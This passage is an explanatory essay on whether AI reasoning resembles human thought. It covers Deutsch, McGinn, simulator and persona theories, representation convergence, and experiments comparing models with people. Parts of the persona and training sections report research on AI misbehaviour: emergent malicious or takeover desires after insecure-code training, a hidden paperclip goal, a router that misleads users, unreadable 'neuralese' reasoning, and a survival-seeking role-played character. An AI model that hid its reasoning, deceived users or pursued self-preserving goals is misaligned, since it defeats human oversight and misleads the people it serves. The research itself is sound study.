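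An AI's weaknesses would still give people some advantages. Someone who knows how to fool an image classifier can do it deliberately, whereas a cat cannot plan to exploit our poor hearing. But an uneven AI is harder to judge from a few tests, because its performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we can miss what it is doing.

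They also predict that humans will keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's, and that an AI that beats us at virtually everything is therefore unlikely. Different architectures are a good reason to expect different strengths, but a weaker reason to expect any particular human strength to last, because developers can work on whatever their systems do badly. Kelly argues that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones, since every design involves trade-offs. But a general AI could overtake humans without outperforming specialised systems, because humans did not evolve to write software or design drugs either.

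### The argument that people are universal explainers

A different objection is that even if AI far outperforms us, the gap between it and us could not be like the gap between us and cats. On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that cats have not, and there is no further threshold for an AI to cross.

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes how a gradually improving system can suddenly become universal, able to do everything in some domain. Ancient number systems grew by adding symbols, so there was always a highest symbol. Our system can write any whole number with only ten symbols because a digit's value depends on its position. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way. They can create explanations, and he calls anything with this ability a universal explainer. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*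 quotes his claim that "there can be only one type of person".

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain or an AI.
2. A person with pen, paper and enough time could carry out any computer program by hand.
3. People and AIs can therefore perform the same computations and differ only in speed and memory.
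4. People can make up for their limited speed and memory with tools, such as notebooks and computers.
5. Anything that can create explanations could, with enough time and memory, understand whatever has an explanation.
6. Everything in the world has an explanation.
7. Humans could therefore understand anything that an AI could.

People who discuss AI online often shorten the argument by going straight from the claim about tools to the conclusion. They say that if an idea is too big to hold in your head, you can write it down and work through it, so a motivated person with enough time could grasp anything that any mind can.

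The shorter version of the argument doesn't work, because being able to carry out every step of a program is different from understanding the result or knowing which steps to carry out. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, including one that simulates a physicist, but nobody would say that the computer itself understands physics. The argument therefore depends on the claim that anything able to create explanations could understand everything that has an explanation.

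It is hard to know whether Deutsch's claim is true. People differ a great deal in what they manage to understand, and many would probably not work out quantum theory even if they never aged and had a computer. If the ability to explain things comes in degrees, an AI could have more of it than we do. Deutsch's supporters can answer that these differences come from knowledge, interest and available time, but nobody lives long enough to test this.

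The comparison with numbers has a similar weakness. The ten digits can express any whole number, but they cannot express a half until someone adds a rule for fractions. Deutsch could reply that people do invent such rules, and that this is the ability he means. People have extended their ideas like this many times, but that doesn't show that they always can.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some things are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and McGinn sees no reason to think humans alone have no limits. He is asking which theories we could understand, whereas Nagel's bat example was about what another creature's experience is like.

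McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We observe our experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he thinks neither can give us a concept of what connects the two. Scientists do form concepts of things nobody can perceive, but he argues that they do it by extending what they can perceive, for example by thinking of molecules as very small objects. Quantum theory is a difficult case for him, since physicists use it successfully even though it describes things that behave unlike anything anyone has seen.

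Deutsch rejects the idea that some things are beyond human understanding, however much computing power we have. He argues that the world would then not be explicable, and that saying so amounts to appealing to the supernatural. This is not a good answer to McGinn, who thinks that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation which our minds cannot grasp but another kind of mind might.

Deutsch also rejects the view, which he attributes to the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Richard Dawkins, that we have no reason to expect human brains to understand the universe, so our success so far has been luck and will probably run out. That success is some evidence for Deutsch's position, because people have come to understand a great deal that had nothing to do with their ancestors' survival. But it doesn't rule out a limit we haven't reached yet, and if we did reach one, we might mistake it for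 another unsolved problem. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind.

### Following every step by hand

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle, understanding it might take them far too long. As Kelly points out, all computers are equivalent only "if you ignore time".

For example, a language model with 100 billion connections might use all of them to produce each piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. Each connection takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each piece takes about 200 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need over 6,000 years to produce one piece and more than three million years to produce an answer 500 pieces long.

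Adding more people would speed up the work without helping anyone understand the answer. If eight billion people shared the work equally and could pass their results along instantly, each would do 25 operations for every piece of text, and they would finish the whole answer in about three and a half hours. Humans would have carried out every step, but none of them would know why the model gave that answer. A computer could do the same work in seconds, but its users would understand the answer no better.

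A defender of Deutsch can reply that nobody understands anything by following every step, because explanations compress the steps. Deutsch holds that an explanation at any level can be fundamental, so an account of the individual operations is no more basic than an account of what they accomplish. Someone who knows that a model multiplies correctly can predict its answer to 347 × 28 by working out the product, 9,716, with a pencil in about a minute.

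This reply works if the system's behaviour follows a simpler pattern, and if someone has found that pattern and can apply it to the case in time. Finding the right pattern can take several attempts. For example, someone who assumed that GPT-4 counted letters as people do would not have expected it to favour numbers that are common in text.

Knowing exactly how a system works doesn't guarantee a shortcut to predicting what it will do. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short code, follow public rules that fit on a few pages. For well-designed ones, though, nobody knows a faster way to find a new message's code than to run the whole procedure.

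An AI might also succeed without having an explanation that it could teach people. Evolution produced eyes without any understanding of optics, and people worked out how eyes function long afterwards. Similarly, if an AI found an effective plan by trying a huge number of possibilities, people might have to work out for themselves why it works. Deutsch's argument gives some reason to hope that they eventually would, but it doesn't put a limit on how long that would take.

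An AI that has an explanation could teach it to people, who can often follow explanations they would never have found on their own. However, they would need to check that it was true. If the AI worked a million times faster than a person, it could do another thousand years of work during the one working day they spent checking.

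## Whether learning from human text produces human-like thought

The way developers build an AI may be better evidence of whether it thinks like people than how far its intelligence exceeds theirs. If so, the first thing to examine in language models is their pretraining on human text.

### What prediction rewards

Marks and colleagues point out that a network needs a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and some representation of each participant's goals, personality and style to continue an argument on a web forum. Pretraining therefore rewards recovering something about the process that produced the text, and that process was usually a person thinking.

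The concepts in the text are human too. The text describes a world that people have already sorted into categories such as chairs, promises and insults, and the network needs those categories to predict what people write. Marks and colleagues say that human concepts and ways of thinking appear to be the "native language" of AI assistants. Anthropic goes further, saying that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

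Anthropic's claim, however, is about the behaviour of models that were all first trained on human text. Concluding that they think like humans requires a further step, from recovering something about a process to carrying out the same process. A weather model represents a good deal about storms without producing wind or rain. Thought may be different, since a simulated multiplication does give the right product. But there are many ways to multiply, so the right product doesn't show that the model used a human method. Text also records the results of thinking better than the thinking itself. A published proof usually leaves out the false starts, so a network that learns to continue proofs must find the next step with little information about how the mathematician found it.

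### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning to predict people is different from becoming like them. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular words in a particular context rather than imitate an average. Parts of her brain may become good at acting drunk, but she does not become drunk. She would still be sober if someone asked her to predict what one of the drunks would say and then act it out.

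Suppose someone repeatedly adjusts her brain, as training adjusts a network, and keeps the changes that improve her predictions. A change that made her drunk would make her thinking sloppy. She might mix up two of the drunks, Alice and Carol, and give one the other's lines. Her predictions would get worse, so the change would not last. Similarly, a network that predicts what people write about taking psychedelics would do badly if its own processing became distorted the way psychedelics distort human thought. It might predict that an English speaker would carry on in Chinese.

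People sometimes predict others by becoming a little like them. To predict what Alice will do when she is angry, someone can let part of themselves get angry and notice how they would then behave. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they say it works because humans all have the same basic brain structure, so each can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A network at the start of training has no such template and has to work out from scratch a wide variety of minds that are nothing like it. They add that good reasoning about a complicated event rarely copies the event step by step, because it has to keep many possibilities open. Even when copying is the best method, they say, it doesn't usually turn the predictor into the thing it predicts.

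They conclude that a friendly or angry assistant is a mask over something not very human-like. They claim that current methods should not produce anything like a human mental state by default, but they do not rule out that some machine could have one. In their view, anyone who thinks the inner actress comes to resemble the outer character needs a further argument.

The example is persuasive largely because being drunk would make the actress worse at prediction, whereas reasoning well would not. If she had to predict a table of sober accountants checking a bill, she would need to be able to add, and an adjustment that made her better at adding would improve her predictions. Training for prediction therefore pushes a network to acquire its writers' skills as well as to avoid their handicaps. How closely it must copy their reasoning depends on what they write down. Any method of adding is enough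 to predict the accountants' total, but predicting their working line by line requires something that produces the same lines.

Human mistakes are closer to the drunkenness in the actress argument. To predict a tired person's arithmetic, a network has to predict when the person will forget to carry a digit. It may do this best by computing the right answer and how tiredness changes it, which isn't how the person made the mistake. If the actress argument is right, a network should share more of people's competent reasoning than of their lapses, because it can represent the lapses without having them.

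The actress is also human. Even sober, she shares a language, a kind of memory and most of her ways of thinking with everyone in the bar, so her case cannot show that something that predicts humans will be unlike them. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this difference between her and an AI, noting that an actress at least has real anger to draw on. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about templates. That claim is true of an untrained network, but the network then trains on trillions of pieces of text. The people who wrote them have a lot in common, and a network would need less machinery to learn what they share once and adjust it for Alice and Carol than to learn each of them separately. It could build the template it lacked at the start this way. Even then, the template might be only one part of a larger system, just as acting drunk is only one of the actress's skills.

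A further difficulty arises once developers turn the network into an assistant. The actress stays sober because she has to tell many drunks apart. If she spent years playing a single role, and nobody cared whether she could still predict Alice or Carol, she would lose that reason to stay unlike her character. She might have other reasons, and playing a careful assistant doesn't involve acting drunk, but the argument about prediction would no longer show that she stayed different from the character.

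Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related case, a network that learns only from kind things people have written, and say its kindness "wouldn't be real." If they mean that it would feel nothing, the comparison with the actress is relevant but doesn't settle the matter. It is harder to say what its reasoning would lack if it reliably worked out what a kind person would do and then did it, even in situations unlike any in its training. The important disagreement is about whether it would be reliable in those situations.

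### Characters without an actor

*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), argues that a pretrained language model has nobody behind its characters, contrary to what the actress comparison assumes. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern what people and rocks do without sharing anyone's goals. The model likewise governs how a text continues without sharing the goals of the characters that appear in it. It will continue a story in which the hero fails as readily as one in which he succeeds. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

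The blog Astral Codex Ten retells an example from janus's essay in which a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. In janus's view, the model was at first continuing a text that contained a question, rather than trying to answer correctly, and many such texts continue with a bad answer.

*Simulators* derives from this what it calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to a limit set by the model's own power. A smarter predictor can therefore still predict less intelligent systems, which contradicts the idea that a superintelligence would be too far above people to model them. But this doesn't make the simulator human-like, because a simulator that can simulate agents with very different goals and abilities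 equally well doesn't particularly resemble any of them.

The essay's case against a hidden actor depends on how pretraining works. An agent that wanted to predict text would want the text to be easy to predict, try to improve itself, and avoid being shut down. Pretraining rewards none of this, because the network's guesses have no consequences. Developers only compare each guess with the next piece of an existing document. An actor who wants to play roles is therefore an extra hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it.

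Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply similar ideas to chatbots, comparing a chatbot to an improv performer who has no script and settles who the character is while playing it. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of one may only be giving answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice in a hidden monologue. Many current models could do this in their chain of thought.

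Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down." In their view, users who trick one into making threats have shown only that the training text includes unpleasant characters, not exposed the chatbot's true self. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an assistant that sounds angry need not be angry, but they expect something alien behind the character, whereas Shanahan and colleagues think the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, someone who understood the character would have little else to discover.

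However, Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models before reinforcement learning, and they say the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after that training. They also warn against taking much comfort from role-play, because if a chatbot with access to email or a bank account plays a character who wants to survive, its actions have real consequences.

### The persona selection model

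Marks and colleagues extend this account to the assistants that companies release. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. If training rewards a certain response to a request, they ask what sort of character would respond that way and predict that the assistant will become more like that character in general.

This explains some odd experimental results. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Neither desire appeared in the code, but a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on essentially the same code no longer had this effect. This is good evidence for the theory,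 because nearly identical code now implied something different about the character. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues also cite what assistants say about themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies." When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock element of stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how training an assistant would reward this. The paperclip answer also shows that the characters available to a model include fictional machines. An assistant that draws on these characters resembles a human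 idea of an AI, which may be quite different from a human.

Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues reply that the network may be representing a sensible assistant but executing it badly, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will have a competent chemist say so. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute with examples of strange behaviour, since human-like behaviour counts in its favour and much of the rest can be explained as poor execution. The theory is easier to test on its predictions about how training on one behaviour will change others. It predicts only that the assistant's motives will be human-like, so the assistant's mistakes and the network's internal steps could still be unlike a person's.

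Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona fully explains the AI's behavior. One possibility is that the network is a "shoggoth," a tentacled alien wearing the assistant as a mask, with its own goals that could override the character's. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, there could be another human-like persona that plays the assistant as an actor plays Hamlet.

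An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism, called a router, chooses which character the network plays. Suppose developers train a network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might normally play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though a careful study of Alice and Bob would find that neither ever lies.

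A coin-flip experiment suggests that later training affects more than the assistant's own lines. The researchers wrote a message in which a *user* offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before later training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test.

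The alien view could explain this if the network itself had acquired the assistant's preferences, but the operating system view could too, if the assistant's traits had spread to other text the network generates. However, Claude Opus 4.6 often behaves like a plain text predictor when the usual dialogue format is missing. For example, when given only a request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file. This is evidence against the network being an agent that pursues its own goals in every context, but Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which of the other views is right.

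### Convergence on the same picture of the world

All of these accounts attribute an AI's likeness to people to human text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever they learn from. This argument could apply even to a system that had never read human text.

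A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can't compare two networks' numbers directly, but they can check whether the networks treat the same things as similar. Huh and colleagues' main measure finds each item's nearest neighbours in both networks, meaning the items with the most similar representations, and calculates what share of them match. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They also gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models.

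Their explanation is that pictures and text are both produced by the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. There, certain learning methods make the similarity between two things *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

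log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. The formula measures how much more often they do so than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for both, and so a network that sees pictures and a network that reads descriptions arrive at the same similarities. Colours give a real example. Similarities that Huh and colleagues calculated from images and from language both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

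Huh and colleagues accept that representations can converge only so far, because real descriptions leave things out and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech." They also accept that systems built for a single purpose may not converge at all. They mention that researchers often try to build AI that thinks like a human, which could make systems look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

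If the hypothesis is right, an AI that learned only from cameras might still share many concepts with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if human brains also use the representation that models converge on, larger models should match brain recordings better, as should models trained on more tasks or several kinds of data. But the hypothesis is that models converge on an accurate representation of the world, so they should resemble people only to the extent that people represent the world accurately. Huh and colleagues say that strong models are alike while weak models differ from one another. Humans might be weak models compared with a superintelligence, so its concepts might differ from ours.

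*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that the measurements can make networks look more similar just because they are larger. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, two unrelated networks score higher as the lists of numbers they use to represent each item get longer relative to the number of items tested. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 50-layer networks 2,500 chances of a lucky result.

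To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the scores many times. They counted agreement as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still matched on which items were near neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

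Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the question remains open because the overall convergence may have disappeared due to how the correction handles the search for the best-matching layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the evidence that representations converge, including those in human brains, is already overwhelming, but that nobody agrees on what they are converging to.

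In Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, the agreement score rose only to 0.16 out of 1. In a test that looked at each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.16 on such a test would be far above chance, but most of the neighbours would still be different.

Even systems whose representations agreed perfectly could use them differently. Two chess players can see a position the same way and choose their moves by different methods. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine what representations do in the system's tasks.

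### Training that rewards results

Pretraining compares a network's output with human writing at every step, while reinforcement learning often compares only the result with a target. Suppose a model works out 347 × 28 twice, once column by column in plain English and once in abbreviations that nobody else could follow. If both attempts reach 9,716 and only the answer counts, they receive the same reward, and if the unreadable method succeeds more often, training will favour it. Marks and colleagues call the possible result "neuralese," a private language that suits the task but makes no sense to people checking the model's reasoning. Their theory doesn't clearly predict whether this will happen. The chain of thought should stay readable if the network treats it as the assistant's thoughts, but may not if the network treats it as just another part of the calculation.

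The same applies to goals. *Simulators* points out that prediction does not push a network towards any one goal, because the people in its training text want incompatible things and pursue them imperfectly. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, pushes a network directly towards whatever earns the reward. The networks that learned Go and chess without human games are an extreme case, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that any agency those networks have cannot have come from a persona.

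But rewarding a network for results, without regard to whether it resembles people, does not necessarily make its reasoning less human-like. People also learn from results, and a chess player who keeps losing with an opening will usually give it up. If a human method is the best one the network can find, reinforcement learning will keep it. The network's reasoning should move furthest from human patterns on tasks where human methods are poor and it can try many alternatives. A superintelligence would presumably have found better methods for many tasks, so there is reason to doubt it would reason about them as people do.

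How much reinforcement learning changes current models depends partly on whether it teaches them new abilities or mostly brings out existing ones. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues also think training tends to reuse what a model has already learned, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. Training can easily turn a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals into a helpful assistant, but it would be harder to adapt those simulated characters to work that no human does, such as reading industrial sensors or directly operating hundreds of factories.

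Some rewards depend on what people like, but these may preserve only the appearance of human-like thought. Marks and colleagues imagine training an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until it found one that held the user's attention. Each character could be thoroughly human-like without caring about engagement, yet the whole system would behave as if it cared.

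Developers greatly expanded this later training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona becoming less useful for predicting what assistants do. They describe this as an intuitive impression and think that much more of this training could still have that effect. The human text now also includes a lot of material about earlier chatbots, which already seems to influence the characters that newer models adopt, so future assistants may partly resemble earlier assistants instead of people.

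## How language models' reasoning compares with people's in experiments

Arguments about training can only suggest how human-like a model's reasoning is. Researchers have tested this by giving models and people the same logic questions, visual puzzles and standard psychology experiments. Most of these studies measure whether models and people give the same answers. A few compare their mistakes or how much work they put in.

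### Lawns and pizza

Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually assumes that they won't get the money unless they mow it. This doesn't follow logically, because "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the speaker could also give $50 to someone who cooked dinner instead. Listeners add the "only if" because they assume the speaker has mentioned the condition that matters.

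People interpret "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" differently from a conditional sentence about payment, even though the two have the same form. Hunger doesn't put pizza in an oven, so people often assume the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Listeners have to use what they know about payment and pizza to work out what the speaker means.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make these two inferences, using short scenarios in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, nobody mows it, and the question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50. In another, John is not hungry, and the question is whether there is pizza in the oven. People are expected to answer no to the first question and yes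 to the second. In the control scenarios, the condition is true and the story establishes whether the outcome is also true, so neither inference is needed.

The final sample had 313 people, about 78 per language. In October and November 2025, the researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and much smaller ones. People made the lawn inference more than 88% of the time and the pizza inference 57% of the time. Models did about as well as people on the controls but much worse when they had to make an inference.

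Most of the models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed strict logic closely and so rarely made either inference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn questions and 3% of the pizza questions. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore scored 97% on the lawn questions but 17% on the pizza questions, because it treated the pizza as depending on John's hunger.

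These scores measure how often a model gives the answer expected of people, which is slightly different from how closely it matches them. A model that always said the pizza was there would have a perfect score, although people said so only 57% of the time. Of the models whose scores Morosi and colleagues report separately, Falcon 7-B, a small model, came closest to people on the pizza questions, at 47%, but it tended to answer yes to everything. The pattern across the two kinds of sentence is better evidence. People change their reading to suit the subject, while most of the models applied one reading throughout.

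Morosi and colleagues attribute this to a "decontextualization bias", a preference for literal meaning that comes from learning language without experience of the world. This explanation fits the twelve strictly logical models better than the eight that read every "if" as "only if", which goes beyond the literal meaning. The questions also look like logic exercises, and a model trained on many exam problems, like a logic student, might treat them that way. Morosi and colleagues accept that testing isolated sentences could underestimate or overestimate how well models do in a longer conversation.

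### Noticing that the rules have changed

A second experiment looked at mistakes as well as correct answers. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), people and models played a guessing game with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "zir".

Participants saw one word at a time and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5 and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 turns, without warning, the correct side swapped for all four words. Someone who realises this after one mistake can immediately switch their answers for the other three words, while someone who learns each word separately will get all four wrong before recovering.

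Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the change. In a session with ten changes, the player had to be right at least nine times. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, met this standard in 16.2% of sessions. These were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into assistants. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, but models overall showed inference significantly less often than people. Among the open-weight models, larger ones showed inference more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of a model's size and the share of its sessions that met the standard.

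When models showed inference, they made mistakes in much the same places as people. Both were almost always wrong on the first turn after a change. On the next turn, people were right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. This resembles the "same errors" sense of likeness, but the method partly guarantees the result, because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions for success on that kind of turn.

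The comparison of rates probably also makes people look better than they are, because the researchers kept only the 41 of 58 participants who were right at least 80% of the time. A person who relearned every word separately would make about four mistakes in each run of 23 or 24 turns, so they would be right at most about 83% of the time, even with no other mistakes. Many people who did this would have been excluded. The gap may still be real, but its size is uncertain.

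Further training can also change this limit. The open-weight models showed inference in 76.1% of sessions after they were trained on sequences from the same kind of game, with different words and orders.

### How long people and models think

People take longer over some problems than others, and so do reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They timed people in milliseconds and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, in each model's chain of thought, because a token count doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

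The published study used seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Within each type, the problems that took people longest also tended to get the longest chains of thought from the models. The same was true between types. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding. In ARC puzzles, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open-weight reasoning models gave similar results. Fedorenko found the match striking because developers want models to get correct answers and don't care whether they do it like humans.

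This is evidence that people and models are alike in what takes them more effort, but some of the similarity would appear even if they used quite different methods. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes longer than multiplying one-digit numbers by nearly any method. A stronger test would use problems that are hard for people for some reason other than the number of steps. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of decisions about moderating online content, mentions that reasoning models use more tokens on information that goes against common associations, which fits with research on implicit bias in people. The logic of such a task is no harder, so the extra effort must have another source, although the models could have picked up the associations from their training text.

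In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and found an important difference. On the ARC-style puzzles, the length of the models' chains of thought again correlated with the time people took, but only modestly (0.16 to 0.30). DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate chain of thought, showed no such correlation. Wang then compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts.

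On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. Models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and more than twice as long before adjusting for puzzle difficulty. People apparently often give up when they aren't making progress, while models keep writing. But some people worked hard and still got the puzzle wrong. Among failed human attempts, the slowest quarter involved a median of 79 edits to the grid, compared with 16 for the fastest quarter.

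The models' failed attempts at the grid puzzles also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length. On a set of problems about relations, failed attempts were more repetitive than successful ones.

The estimates pointed the same way on a set of intuitive reasoning problems, but the results for relational problems were less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately on those relational problems, both spent longer on successful attempts. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on them, so there is little data on failed attempts. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so comparing successes with failures on a problem means comparing different models. People may give up partly because of boredom or pay, and nothing similar stops a model.

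Wang summarises three responses that question what the original correlation means. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism. Hu suggested that the intermediate text may be a kind of performance rather than a record of the work. Vankov and colleagues found that making models reason for longer hardly changed their accuracy on five of six tasks, which is surprising if the tokens measure necessary effort. De Varda and colleagues replied to all three that the correlation is a real regularity that deserves an explanation, but they left open whether the same procedure produces it in people and models.

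Two later studies varied how much the models reason. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising or lowering a model's reasoning budget had no systematic effect on how well its effort matched human response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the match again in problems that involve choosing an explanation for some evidence. That study suggests that people and models may face similar constraints despite being made of different materials. This would explain why the same problems take both more effort, even if they solve them by different steps.

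### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model, Centaur, specifically to do what people do, whereas the models discussed so far learned to write text or solve problems and were compared with people afterwards. They made it by further training an existing language model on records of human choices in psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

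The preprint *Centaur* (2024) compares this with an old proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival theories of the mind would compete across ten experiments. Binz and colleagues say that Centaur went through the equivalent of sixteen decathlons and won every one. They concluded that learning general models of cognition from data was a promising direction. Pirolli notes that they originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned this down in the final paper, published in 2025.

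Pirolli thinks the research leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that two systems can produce the same outputs using entirely different mechanisms. Researchers who judge systems only by their outputs will therefore count one that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. The paper recommends also checking whether a system is structured like the mind it is supposed to explain.

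The critics are right that predicting people's choices more accurately doesn't by itself explain them. Psychologists' specialised models are usually built on a claim about how people choose, for example that people give more weight to recent rewards. Centaur can predict the same choices without anyone knowing what it has learned about the people making them. The preprint itself describes turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. An accurate predictor could help with that, because if it predicts choices that a theory gets wrong, those choices must follow some pattern that the theory misses.

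Like the chess program Maia, Centaur matches people's choices because it was trained to, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would make the same choices.

### Why a shared mistake is better evidence than a shared answer

Different methods agree when they work and tend to fail in different ways, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a shared method than a shared correct answer is. As an invented example, suppose multiple-choice questions have one right answer and four wrong ones, and people who get a question wrong pick the same wrong answer 75% of the time. A system that reasons like people would also make that popular mistake in 75% of its errors, while a system whose errors fall evenly on the four wrong answers would make it in 25%. An error is therefore three times as likely to be the popular mistake if the system reasons like people, and five errors on unrelated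 questions are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to all be popular mistakes. But if both systems are right 90% of the time, even a thousand correct answers would not help tell them apart.

A third system could learn to make the popular mistake by reading many examples of people making it. It would also choose that answer in 75% of its errors. The mistakes it shared with people, however many, would not distinguish it from a system that went wrong for the same reasons people do.

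### Fallacies in 38 models

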